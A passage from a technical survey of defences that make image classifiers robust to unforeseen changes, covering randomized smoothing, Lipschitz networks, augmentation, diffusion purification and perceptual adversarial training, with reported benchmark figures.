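The proof holds however $f$ works. The bound $R$ is also tight, meaning that for any change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same vote shares changes its prediction. In practice, though, $f$ has to classify noisy images well, which ordinary classifiers rarely do, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. More recent systems often use a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. The denoiser then counts as part of $f$, so the proof still applies.

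### Sampling, errors and abstentions

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the certification procedure estimates them:

1. Classify about 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify a fresh and much larger set of copies, often 10,000 or 100,000, and count the candidate's votes.
3. Compute a lower bound on the candidate's true vote share that is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, usually 0.001.
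4. If the bound is above one half, return the candidate with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{bound})$. Otherwise abstain.

Step 4 assumes the worst case, in which all the other votes go to one class. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote for the candidate, the bound is about 0.890 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.61. $\alpha$ limits the chance of a false certificate for each input, so a developer who certifies 50,000 images should allow for up to about 50 false certificates.

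The number of copies sampled also limits the certified radius. Even if the classifier gives every copy the same label, 10,000 copies can certify a radius of at most $3.2\sigma$, and 100,000 copies at most $3.8\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image with 100,000 copies. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

Predicting without computing a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images; with 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. The certificate rules out a different answer within the radius, but an attacker can still make the classifier abstain, because a change just inside the radius can bring the vote close to a tie.

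Discarding noisy copies that seem unreliable and computing the radius from the rest invalidates the proof. Suppose a system discards nine of every ten copies, and class A wins 90% of the remaining votes. Putting 0.9 into the formula gives a radius of 0.64 when $\sigma = 0.5$. But A has only 9% of all the copies, and if the other surviving votes go to one class, that class has 1%. With these shares the formula gives 0.25. The discarded copies must stay in the total because their share can change as the input moves, and the proof doesn't otherwise allow for that. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) analysed a publicly released filter and found predictions that changed inside radii computed from the surviving votes.

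*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by sampling from a locally linear approximation of the network. Its confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for approximation error, so its certified accuracies are not comparable with those of methods that sample the network itself.

### Networks with a built-in speed limit

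A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. Smoothing already imposes such a limit. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit the input moves. Lipschitz networks apply the limit directly to their logits, the scores they give to the classes. Certifying a prediction then takes one pass through the network and involves no sampling error.

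Suppose the top logit of a 1-Lipschitz network exceeds the runner-up by 0.7. The shortest way to close this gap is to lower the top logit by 0.35 and raise the runner-up by 0.35, which moves the vector of logits by $\sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.49$. The output can't move farther than the input, so the attacker must move the input at least that far. In general,

$$R = \frac{\text{logit margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

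A large margin guarantees little robustness if $L$ is large or unknown. Brau and colleagues show a photograph on which a standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 can reduce that margin to zero. On the same photograph, a Lipschitz network has a certified radius of 0.24.

The Lipschitz constant of a whole network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the constant is the largest singular value of $W$, meaning the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. Thirty layers that each stretch by up to 1.5 give a bound of about 190,000, which makes the certificate useless even if the network is really much less sensitive. Designers therefore try to keep each $W$ orthogonal, so that it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. They have three main ways to do this:

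- Add a penalty on $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$ to the training loss. This pushes $W$ towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it.
- Compute $W$ from unrestricted parameters $\theta$ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as $W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$. In two dimensions, this is a rotation.
- Start with an orthogonal $W$ and make every training update a small rotation.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use small rotations to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. To save compute, they approximate each rotation, and once per pass over the data they remove the accumulated error by replacing $W$ with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Their network, also called LipNeXt, can't use attention, the central operation of transformers, because attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the same input, so its sensitivity has no fixed limit. LipNeXt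 instead shifts some of its internal features by one position, which mixes information between neighbouring parts of the image without changing any lengths.

Training also has to widen the margins, or the certificates will be correct but cover only tiny radii. A common loss is $\max(0, \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon - \text{margin})$, where the margin is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The loss is zero only when the network classifies the example correctly and certifies it at radius $\varepsilon$.

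The radius is valid only if the program never underestimates $L$. One standard method, power iteration, approaches the largest singular value from below. If it stops at 0.9 when the true value is 1, the radius comes out 11% too large. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of published certification code in which the code certified a model on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, enforce their limit only at randomly sampled points, so they describe the resulting robustness as empirical rather than certified.

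### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. No attack within that radius can reduce the model's accuracy on the test inputs below this share, apart from sampling error in the case of smoothing. Testing a model with an attack, by contrast, gives only a lower bound on the robust risk.

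The smoothing results below come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues' *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025). They fine-tuned a classifier on images for which the diffusion model's noise estimate was wrong in the most damaging way.

| Dataset and method | Radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.14 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
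| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.28 | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 0.42 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 0.25 | 69.6% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 0.5 | 62.8% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing | 1.0 | 46.6% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 0.5 | 74% | 79% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 1.0 | 64% | 79% |
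| ImageNet, smoothing | 2.0 | 40% | 68% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | 3.0 | 29% | 68% |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt has much higher clean accuracy and is the better choice at small radii, while smoothing is better at larger ones. LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results depend partly on extra training images generated by a diffusion model. A smaller version trained without them certified 43.3% at radius 0.42. The smoothing method isn't the best of its kind at every radius. In the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, a 2019 method certified 74.9% at radius 0.25 and 63.4% at 0.5.

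On ImageNet, smoothing is far ahead. A likely reason is that it can use a pretrained transformer. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the denoiser and classifier together have about a third as many parameters as LipNeXt. But the smoothing figures come from only 100 images, so the 64% could be off by about 9 points either way. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1.0.

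Noise also lowers clean accuracy. According to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), the large version of the BEiT transformer classifies 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly without smoothing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports clean accuracies of 74.4% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 56.0% at $\sigma = 1.0$ for a BEiT classifier of this size behind a denoiser, counting abstentions as errors.

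No single noise level suits every radius. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues certified 57.0% at radius 0.5 with $\sigma = 0.25$, but nothing at radius 1.0, because with 10,000 copies the largest radius they could certify was $3.2 \times 0.25 = 0.8$. With $\sigma = 1.0$, they certified 32.2% and 19.3% at these radii. They therefore used a second smoothed model to pick $\sigma$ for each input. The certificate holds only where neither the choice of $\sigma$ nor the prediction can change. This method certified 8.8% at radius 1.75, where a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 cannot certify anything. At radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, though, the fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certified more.

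### Changes outside the ball

These certificates need no model of how an attacker searches, but the developer still chooses the norm and the radius, which define the set of allowed perturbations. A radius of 1.0 is small, allowing one pixel value to change by 255 steps or 1,000 values to change by 8 steps each. Some familiar changes would move the 224-by-224 colour photograph used earlier to compare distances much farther than the largest ImageNet radius above.

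| Change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Largest radius in the ImageNet results | 3.0 |
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 12.2 |
| A sharp vertical edge between black and white moves one pixel sideways | 25.9 |
| A polygon changes every value in 10,000 pixels by 0.5 | 86.6 |

A slight rotation moves most of the edges in a picture, so the rotated picture can easily fall outside the ball. The model may still classify that picture correctly, but the certificate provides no evidence that it will.

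The mismatch with limits on each pixel grows with the number of pixel values $d$. If every value can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the longest change has length $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, so a Euclidean certificate covers all these changes only if $R \ge \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. For the photograph, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so a radius of 1.0 covers all changes of only up to 0.66 steps per value on the 255-step colour scale. Even 100,000 unanimous votes at $\sigma = 1$ cover only 2.5 steps, while the adversarial training of the ImageNet ResNet-50 used 8.

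Cohen and colleagues' radius is tight, so no proof that uses only the vote shares under Gaussian noise can remove this limit. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) nevertheless describes converting Euclidean certificates in this way as the state of the art for certified $L_\infty$ robustness.

Higher resolution alone need not shrink the limit per pixel, because larger images tolerate more noise. Enlarging a picture from 56 to 224 pixels per side makes $\sqrt{d}$ four times as large. But averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels divides the noise by four, so the classifier can tolerate four times the original $\sigma$, and the limit per pixel stays the same. The limit shrinks when the classifier needs detail in the extra pixels that the noise would destroy.

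The same mismatch can appear with far fewer input features. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies radii of 0.05 and 0.15 for a detector of network attacks. The detector has roughly 14 to 27 protected features, and changing all of them by 0.05 produces a change of length 0.19 to 0.26. This exceeds both radii, so the certificates don't fully cover changes of up to 0.05 per feature.

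### Certificates for other kinds of change

*Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites versions of smoothing for image transformations and for patches, which alter one part of a picture. For rotation, it is natural to randomize the angle instead of the pixels. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the vote shares are 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 12.8 degrees. A sound certificate must also allow for rounding and interpolation, because rotating a digital image twice doesn't give exactly the same pixels as rotating it once by the total angle. The certificate would still not cover a rotation combined with a coloured polygon.

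Another approach keeps the Lipschitz argument but uses a different distance. Khan and colleagues describe a classifier from 2022 that compares images with stored examples using LPIPS, a distance that estimates how different two pictures look to a person. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was 80.3% and its certified accuracy was 40.5%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 71.6% clean accuracy and 9.8% accuracy under attack. The guarantee covers subtle-looking changes only to the extent that LPIPS matches human perception.

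For text, Brau and colleagues describe networks that limit how much the output can change with each insertion, deletion or substitution, so the radius is a number of edits. A small number of edits can still reverse the meaning of a sentence. Replacing "now" with "not" turns "the food is now good" into "the food is not good". If a model that judges whether reviews are positive certifies either sentence against a single edit, it must give both the same label, so one label will be wrong.

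## Augmenting training images and cleaning inputs

Developers who don't need a certificate can instead prepare for unexpected changes by varying the training images, using a larger model with more data, or cleaning each input before classifying it. The basic versions of these methods don't require examples of attacks.

### Varying the training images

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of images that keep their original labels. Networks tend to memorize the particular alterations, so one trained on a certain kind of blur may still fail on another. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, therefore create a new random mixture each time:

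1. Pick one to three simple operations at random, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of colours, and apply them in sequence.
2. Do this three times, starting from the original image each time.
3. Average the three results with random weights.
4. Blend this average with the original, again with a random weight.

A long sequence of operations can make an image unrecognizable. Averaging and blending keep the variety while staying closer to the original.

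AugMix makes two such mixtures of each image and penalizes the network when its predictions for the three versions disagree. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the predicted class probabilities for the original and the two mixtures, and $M$ is their average, the loss is

$$L(p_0, y) + \frac{\lambda}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\|\, M).$$

The sum divided by 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The divergence is zero when all three predictions agree. With two classes and predicted probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 for "dog", it is 0.059.

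The tests used 15 corruptions, including noise, blur and fog, and AugMix's training operations excluded anything similar. On CIFAR-10, AugMix cut the average error of four networks on corrupted images from 29.0% to 12.5%. Adversarial training reduced it only to 27.2% and raised the error on clean images from 5.4% to 17.3%, while AugMix lowered the clean error to 5.1%. For one of the networks, most of the gain on corrupted images came from the variety of the training images. A single random sequence of operations cut the error from 26.9% to 17.0%, mixing several sequences brought it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency penalty brought it to 11.2%.

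The developer still has to choose operations that preserve the label. Changing a bird's colours, for example, can make it look like another species.

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) adds more complex patterns to training images. The patterns come from 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular units of a neural network. The method starts with a training image or an altered copy of it, then mixes in one of these pictures or another altered copy, by addition or multiplication, up to four times. The label stays the same.

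| Error on CIFAR-10 | Random corruptions | Optimized pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 26.4% | 91.3% |
| AugMix without the consistency penalty | 12.4% | 86.8% |
| PixMix | 9.5% | 82.1% |

The comparison leaves out AugMix's consistency penalty because it needs at least three times as much memory per batch, so AugMix may perform better than these results suggest. Both methods cut the error on corruptions by more than half but barely helped against the attack, which could change each colour value by only 2 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced the accuracy of every method tested to zero. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (2021) also found that networks trained with AugMix alone classified less than 4% of images correctly under attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the change, though they had some resistance to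 attacks that limit the change to each pixel.

### Random fog and optimized fog

A corruption test uses random fog, but an attacker needs only one fog pattern that causes an error on a given image. Suppose that, for each photograph, 1% of possible fog patterns cause an error. The model is then 99% accurate in random fog, but an attacker who tries 500 random patterns on each photograph will succeed on 99.3% of the photographs. An attacker who can follow the gradient usually needs far fewer attempts.

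The gap can be even larger for noise. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear score gives them all weights of the same size $w$, and each value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically changes by about $\varepsilon w\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388\,\varepsilon w$. If an attacker chooses the directions, the effects add up to $150{,}528\,\varepsilon w$, 388 times as much. Real networks are not linear, but the example shows how a model can tolerate heavy noise and still fail under a tiny optimized change.

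Kaufmann and colleagues' fog attack tunes the parameters of an algorithm that normally draws random fog. Their snow attack tunes the brightness and direction of the flakes, and light snow tuned this way caused more errors than heavy random snow. They score robustness on a scale where 100 matches a model trained on the attack being tested. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's score against optimized fog from 15.8 to 28.6, and its average score over six held-out attacks from 13.2 to 23.2. The score stayed at 1.8 against an attack on the frequencies in a compressed JPEG image.

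Adversarial training on Euclidean changes reached an average of 50.7. The comparison is loose, because that network trained on only 100 categories, but the difference is large. However, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 86.7% to 76.8%, while AugMix raised it from 94.2% to 95.1%. Augmentation therefore gives some protection against unforeseen attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, but much less protection than adversarial training.

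### More data and larger models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel et al., 2025) compares 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The test images were altered in six ways: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, pasted objects, common corruptions, and artistic renditions such as cartoons and sculptures. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a model misclassifies once they are altered.

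Taken alone, a tenfold increase in training data went with a success rate 3.2 percentage points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with one 13.4 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both together, with $D$ for the number of images and $N$ for the number of model parameters:

$$\text{success rate (\%)} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10} D - 12.53\log_{10} N.$$

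Increasing the data from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the predicted rate by 13.5 points in the fit that uses data alone, but by only 2.0 points in the joint fit. Most of the apparent benefit of data in this sample therefore seems to come from model size. More data may still help a given model. CLIP models learn from images paired with text, and among those of the same design, more data almost always helped.

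Data quality also seems to matter. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest attack success rate at 10.3%, while the joint formula predicts about 20% for a model of that size trained on that many images. Two SigLIP models nearly matched DINOv2's rate, but they trained on about 155 times as many images. The study compared existing models that also differ in architecture and training method, so it can't isolate the effect of curation.

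None of the attacks used a model's gradient, and most were random or fixed alterations, so these results are better evidence about robustness to natural shift than to a determined attacker. DINOv2 itself did badly when Kaufmann and colleagues optimized small pixel changes against it. Zimmerli and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on geometric masks protected it from masks with new shapes but not from masks in new colours.

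### Cleaning an input with a diffusion model

Purification changes the classifier's input and leaves the classifier unchanged. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known method. It uses a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into realistic images by removing it in many small steps.

1. Add Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to the input, giving $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$. A smaller $\alpha$ means more noise.
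2. Run the diffusion model from that noise level until it has removed the noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise should mask the attacker's changes, and the diffusion model, trained only on clean images, should fill in plausible detail. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much destroys the object. On CIFAR-10, raising the noise level from 7.5% to 10% of the full diffusion process lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under one attack from 77.4% to 81.4%. Small image warps needed a level of 15%. Choosing the noise level therefore involves guessing the attack's size, even though the method never trains on attacks.

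Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but not that the distributions are close at the noise levels used in practice. At the 10% level, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 steps out of 255 moves the noisy image by a Euclidean distance of about 3.3, or ten standard deviations, so a clear trace of the attack can remain. Their bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one limits the damage from purification, but it is never smaller than the attacker's original change, so it doesn't prove that purification helps.

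*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purifiers rarely restore the original response. More often they weaken the perturbation or push it in a consistent direction, and an attacker may be able to exploit that regularity.

### DiffPure before and after stronger tests

In 2022, DiffPure classified 70.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. The result may overstate DiffPure's robustness, because attacking a purifier properly requires the gradient through every denoising step, which can take an impractical amount of memory.

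Many evaluations had avoided this with an approximation called BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. BPDA works for mild filters but works poorly for diffusion models, which substantially alter even clean images. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving another equation, but its accuracy depends on that of the numerical solver.

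In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed the gradient directly through a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. They averaged it over 20 random runs and used it for projected gradient ascent. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% when the same attack used the adjoint method and 46.8% when it used the direct gradient. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%, and DISCO, which doesn't use diffusion, fell from 47.2% to zero. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a separate re-evaluation that measured DiffPure's accuracy at 45.8%.

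DiffPure therefore no longer outperforms adversarial training on the attack used in training, but it may still do so on other attacks. The table compares the original 2022 figures for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with those from a stricter test in *AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The $L_\infty$ attack could change each value by up to 8 steps, and the $L_2$ attack could make a change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.

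| Accuracy under attack | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on $L_\infty$ | 49.0% | 19.2% |
| Adversarial training on $L_2$ | 39.5% | 47.8% |
| DiffPure, 2022 test | 70.0% | 70.9% |
| DiffPure, 2026 test | 38.0% | 54.7% |

DiffPure's 54.7% is far above the 19.2% of the network trained on $L_\infty$ attacks, though the tests come from different papers and may use different settings.

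Testing a purifier thoroughly also takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack that used a substitute network to compute the gradient left a diffusion purifier's accuracy at 69%, about the same as without an attack. Computing the gradient through the whole defence cut average accuracy to 19.9%, but took two data-centre GPUs two days. *NADD* (2026), which presents a newer diffusion purifier, also computes the gradient through the whole defence, but tests only 512 images because of the computation required.

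### Purifiers that train on attacks

AMRM-Pure, the method of Dou and colleagues, uses a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Tiny adversarial changes make this reconstruction much worse. The purifier therefore adjusts the input $x$ in small steps that lower the reconstruction loss $L_{\text{rec}}$:

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(x - \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x)\big).$$

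The clipping limits the total change. The procedure resembles a projected gradient attack run in reverse, except that it needs no label. One version uses a masked autoencoder for the reconstruction, and a stronger one uses MaskDiT, a diffusion model that also trains on images with hidden patches.

The strongest variants also train the purifier against attacks. Dou and colleagues generated attacks on the purifier and classifier together, then trained the purifier so that the classifier got the attacked images right. They trained on $L_\infty$ attacks and tested on $L_2$ attacks and on $L_1$ attacks, which limit the sum of all the pixel changes. ADBM, another diffusion purifier in the comparison, had the same kind of fine-tuning.

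| Accuracy under attack | Fine-tuned on | CIFAR-10, $L_1$ | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ | CIFAR-100, $L_1$ | CIFAR-100, $L_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | No attacks | 44.3% | 60.8% | 13.5% | 27.5% |
| ADBM | $L_\infty$ | 49.6% | 63.3% | – | – |
| AMRM-Pure, masked autoencoder | $L_\infty$ | 44.4% | 60.7% | 13.0% | 29.6% |
| AMRM-Pure, MaskDiT | $L_\infty$ | 65.1% | 73.6% | 41.2% | 43.3% |

The best purifier was trained against an attacker, although that training did not include $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacks. Without fine-tuning, the MaskDiT version scored 64.5% against $L_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, so fine-tuning accounted for about 9 points of its 13-point advantage over DiffPure. The $L_1$ comparison does not include an AMRM-Pure variant without fine-tuning.

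The unseen attacks are also fairly close to the one used in training. An $L_2$ change of length 1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each value by 4.6 steps, well within the 8 steps the $L_\infty$ test allows. Good results on these attacks are therefore only weak evidence of robustness to fog or coloured polygons.

AMRM-Pure's lead over adversarial training depends on the test. Under AutoAttack, the fine-tuned MaskDiT version scored 75.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.4% for the best adversarially trained network. Under projected gradient ascent averaged over 20 runs, the MaskDiT version's score dropped to 62.1%. The lower figure is safer to use, given what happened to DiffPure.

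### Choosing among augmentation, scale and purification

Augmentation requires the least compute for a developer who can retrain the model. It adds work during training but none to later predictions, and it is particularly effective against natural corruptions. PixMix needs about two alterations per image, compared with up to nine for AugMix. A developer who lacks the resources to train a large model can often start from a pretrained one. Unlike extra training data, a larger model increases the compute needed for every prediction.

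Purification suits a classifier that the developer can't change, because basic DiffPure needs neither the classifier's weights nor its training data. Fine-tuning a purifier requires gradients from a classifier, but they can come from a different classifier than the one being protected. Dou and colleagues paired a ResNet-50 with the MaskDiT purifier, which had been fine-tuned with a different classifier. Accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack was 54.2%, compared with 38.0% for DiffPure.

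The main drawback is that purification is slow. With batches of 32 ImageNet images, DiffPure took 81.5 seconds and the fine-tuned MaskDiT version took 62.5. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reduces the denoising to one step, which takes about 0.1 seconds per image. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use. They also considered it unable to defend against colour changes, so it would be a poor choice for an image filter that has to handle coloured polygons.

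None of the three methods guarantees anything about a particular prediction. A developer who needs a guarantee can use the same kind of denoiser inside randomized smoothing, but each certificate requires classifying thousands of noisy copies of the input.

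## Training on stand-in perturbations and internal representations

Unlike augmentation and basic purification, some methods search for the worst case during training. They search over a broad or abstract class of perturbations, which stands in for attacks that the developer can't name. These perturbations may be any changes that a person would barely notice, or changes to a network's hidden layers that correspond to no particular input. Some methods for language models go further and train on the harmful outputs themselves.

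### Limiting how different an image looks

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replace the usual limit on pixel changes with a limit on LPIPS, the distance that estimates how different two pictures look to a person. It takes four steps to compute:

1. Run both images through an image classifier and record the activations in several hidden layers.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the activations so that together they have length 1.
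3. Divide by the square root of the layer's size, so that large layers don't dominate, and join everything into one long vector $\phi(x)$.
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two vectors.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) then solves the usual problem with this distance:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

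Projecting an image back inside this limit is difficult because the limit depends on a neural network. During training, the inner search therefore maximizes the loss minus $\lambda\max(0, \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon)$, which penalizes only distance beyond the limit. This is a soft cap like those that Birrell and Shen study. The vector $\phi$ can come from a separate network, such as the older image classifier AlexNet, or from the network being trained, in which case the distance measure changes during training.

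Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human judgement by showing people pairs of images for one second each and asking whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs from seven kinds of attack. The average AlexNet-based distance for an attack correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show that the distance is right for individual images.

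The study also suggests why training with pixel limits protects poorly against other kinds of attack. Attacks that people find equally noticeable can have very different pixel distances, so a limit that included them all would be large enough to harm training. Their LPIPS distances are similar, so a moderate LPIPS limit can include them all.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories. The spatial attack warps the image slightly, and the JPEG attack alters the frequencies in the image's compressed form. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all five attacks.

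| Training | Unaltered | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, $L_\infty$ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| PAT | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

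The PAT network was not trained on any of the five attacks, yet its accuracy against all of them together was more than twice that of the next best network. The advantage comes from the spatial and recolouring attacks. $L_2$ training did slightly better on the other three.

$L_2$ training scores 39.2% and PAT scores 46.4%, averaged over the attacks that each network hadn't trained on. Laidlaw and colleagues report the same figure for PAT but 31.5% for $L_2$ training. They seem to have divided the $L_2$ network's total by five, although only four of the attacks were new to it.

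On CIFAR-10, PAT was about as accurate against the four test attacks together (21.9%) as a network trained on all four by always using the most damaging one (21.4%), and PAT took a quarter of the training time. With AlexNet as the measure, PAT reached 27.8%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.4% to 71.6%.

These attacks are fairly close to the perturbations used in training. Nearly every image on which the $L_2$ or spatial attack succeeded was also vulnerable to a perceptual attack, so they mostly lie inside the set that PAT tries to cover. PAT does not try to cover visible changes such as patches, and would therefore also exclude most coloured polygons. It also does not make a network robust to its own stand-in, perceptual perturbations. The strongest perceptual attack cut the accuracy of the PAT network in the table to 2.4%.

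### From a known source to an unknown target

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, ask when protection against one perturbation set should extend to a larger one. Call the set used in training the source, $S(x)$, and the attacker's real set the target, $T(x)$, which contains the source. Split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier. The variation of $h$ over a perturbation set $N$ is the farthest apart that two members of the set can push the features, averaged over the data:

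$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Suppose the loss rises by at most $K$ for each unit that the features move. The unaltered input belongs to $S(x)$, so the worst loss in the source is at least the loss on that input. The worst member of $T(x)$ can exceed the loss on the unaltered input only by $K$ times the distance between their features. Averaging over the data gives a bound on the robust risk under the target:

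$$R_T(\theta) \le R_S(\theta) + K\,V(h,T).$$

A developer who doesn't know $T$ can't compute $V(h,T)$. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that there is an increasing function $s$, called an expansion function, such that $V(h,T) \le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor $h$ that the model could learn. If $s$ exists, lowering the variation over the source, $V(h,S)$, also lowers the upper bound on $V(h,T)$, even though the developer knows neither $T$ nor $s$.

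If the source contains only the unaltered input, its variation is always zero, however the model behaves on other inputs, so in general no expansion function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists for linear feature extractors when the source and the added perturbations are norm balls and the extractor does not stretch any direction too much more than another. They have no such proof for neural networks, so they measured both variations on 315 saved versions of CIFAR-10 networks for each source and drew the lowest straight line through the origin that lay above all the points.

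| Source | Target | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ changes of 8 steps | $L_\infty$ changes of 16 steps | 1.72 |
| $L_\infty$ changes of 8 steps | The same, plus $L_2$ changes of 0.5 | 1.00 |
| $L_2$ changes of 0.5 | $L_2$ changes of 1 | 1.14 |
| $L_2$ changes of 0.5 | The same, plus $L_\infty$ changes of 8 steps | 16.12 |

Reducing the source variation from 3 to 1 lowers the limit on the extra loss from $5.16K$ to $1.72K$ when the slope is 1.72. But when the slope is 16.12, the limit is still $16.12K$ at a source variation of 1, which is probably too loose to be useful. The lines describe only the networks and norm balls that Dai and colleagues measured, so there is no slope for fog or polygons.

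The training method, variation regularization, adds the source variation to the adversarial loss:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)} L(\theta,x',y_i) + \lambda \max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

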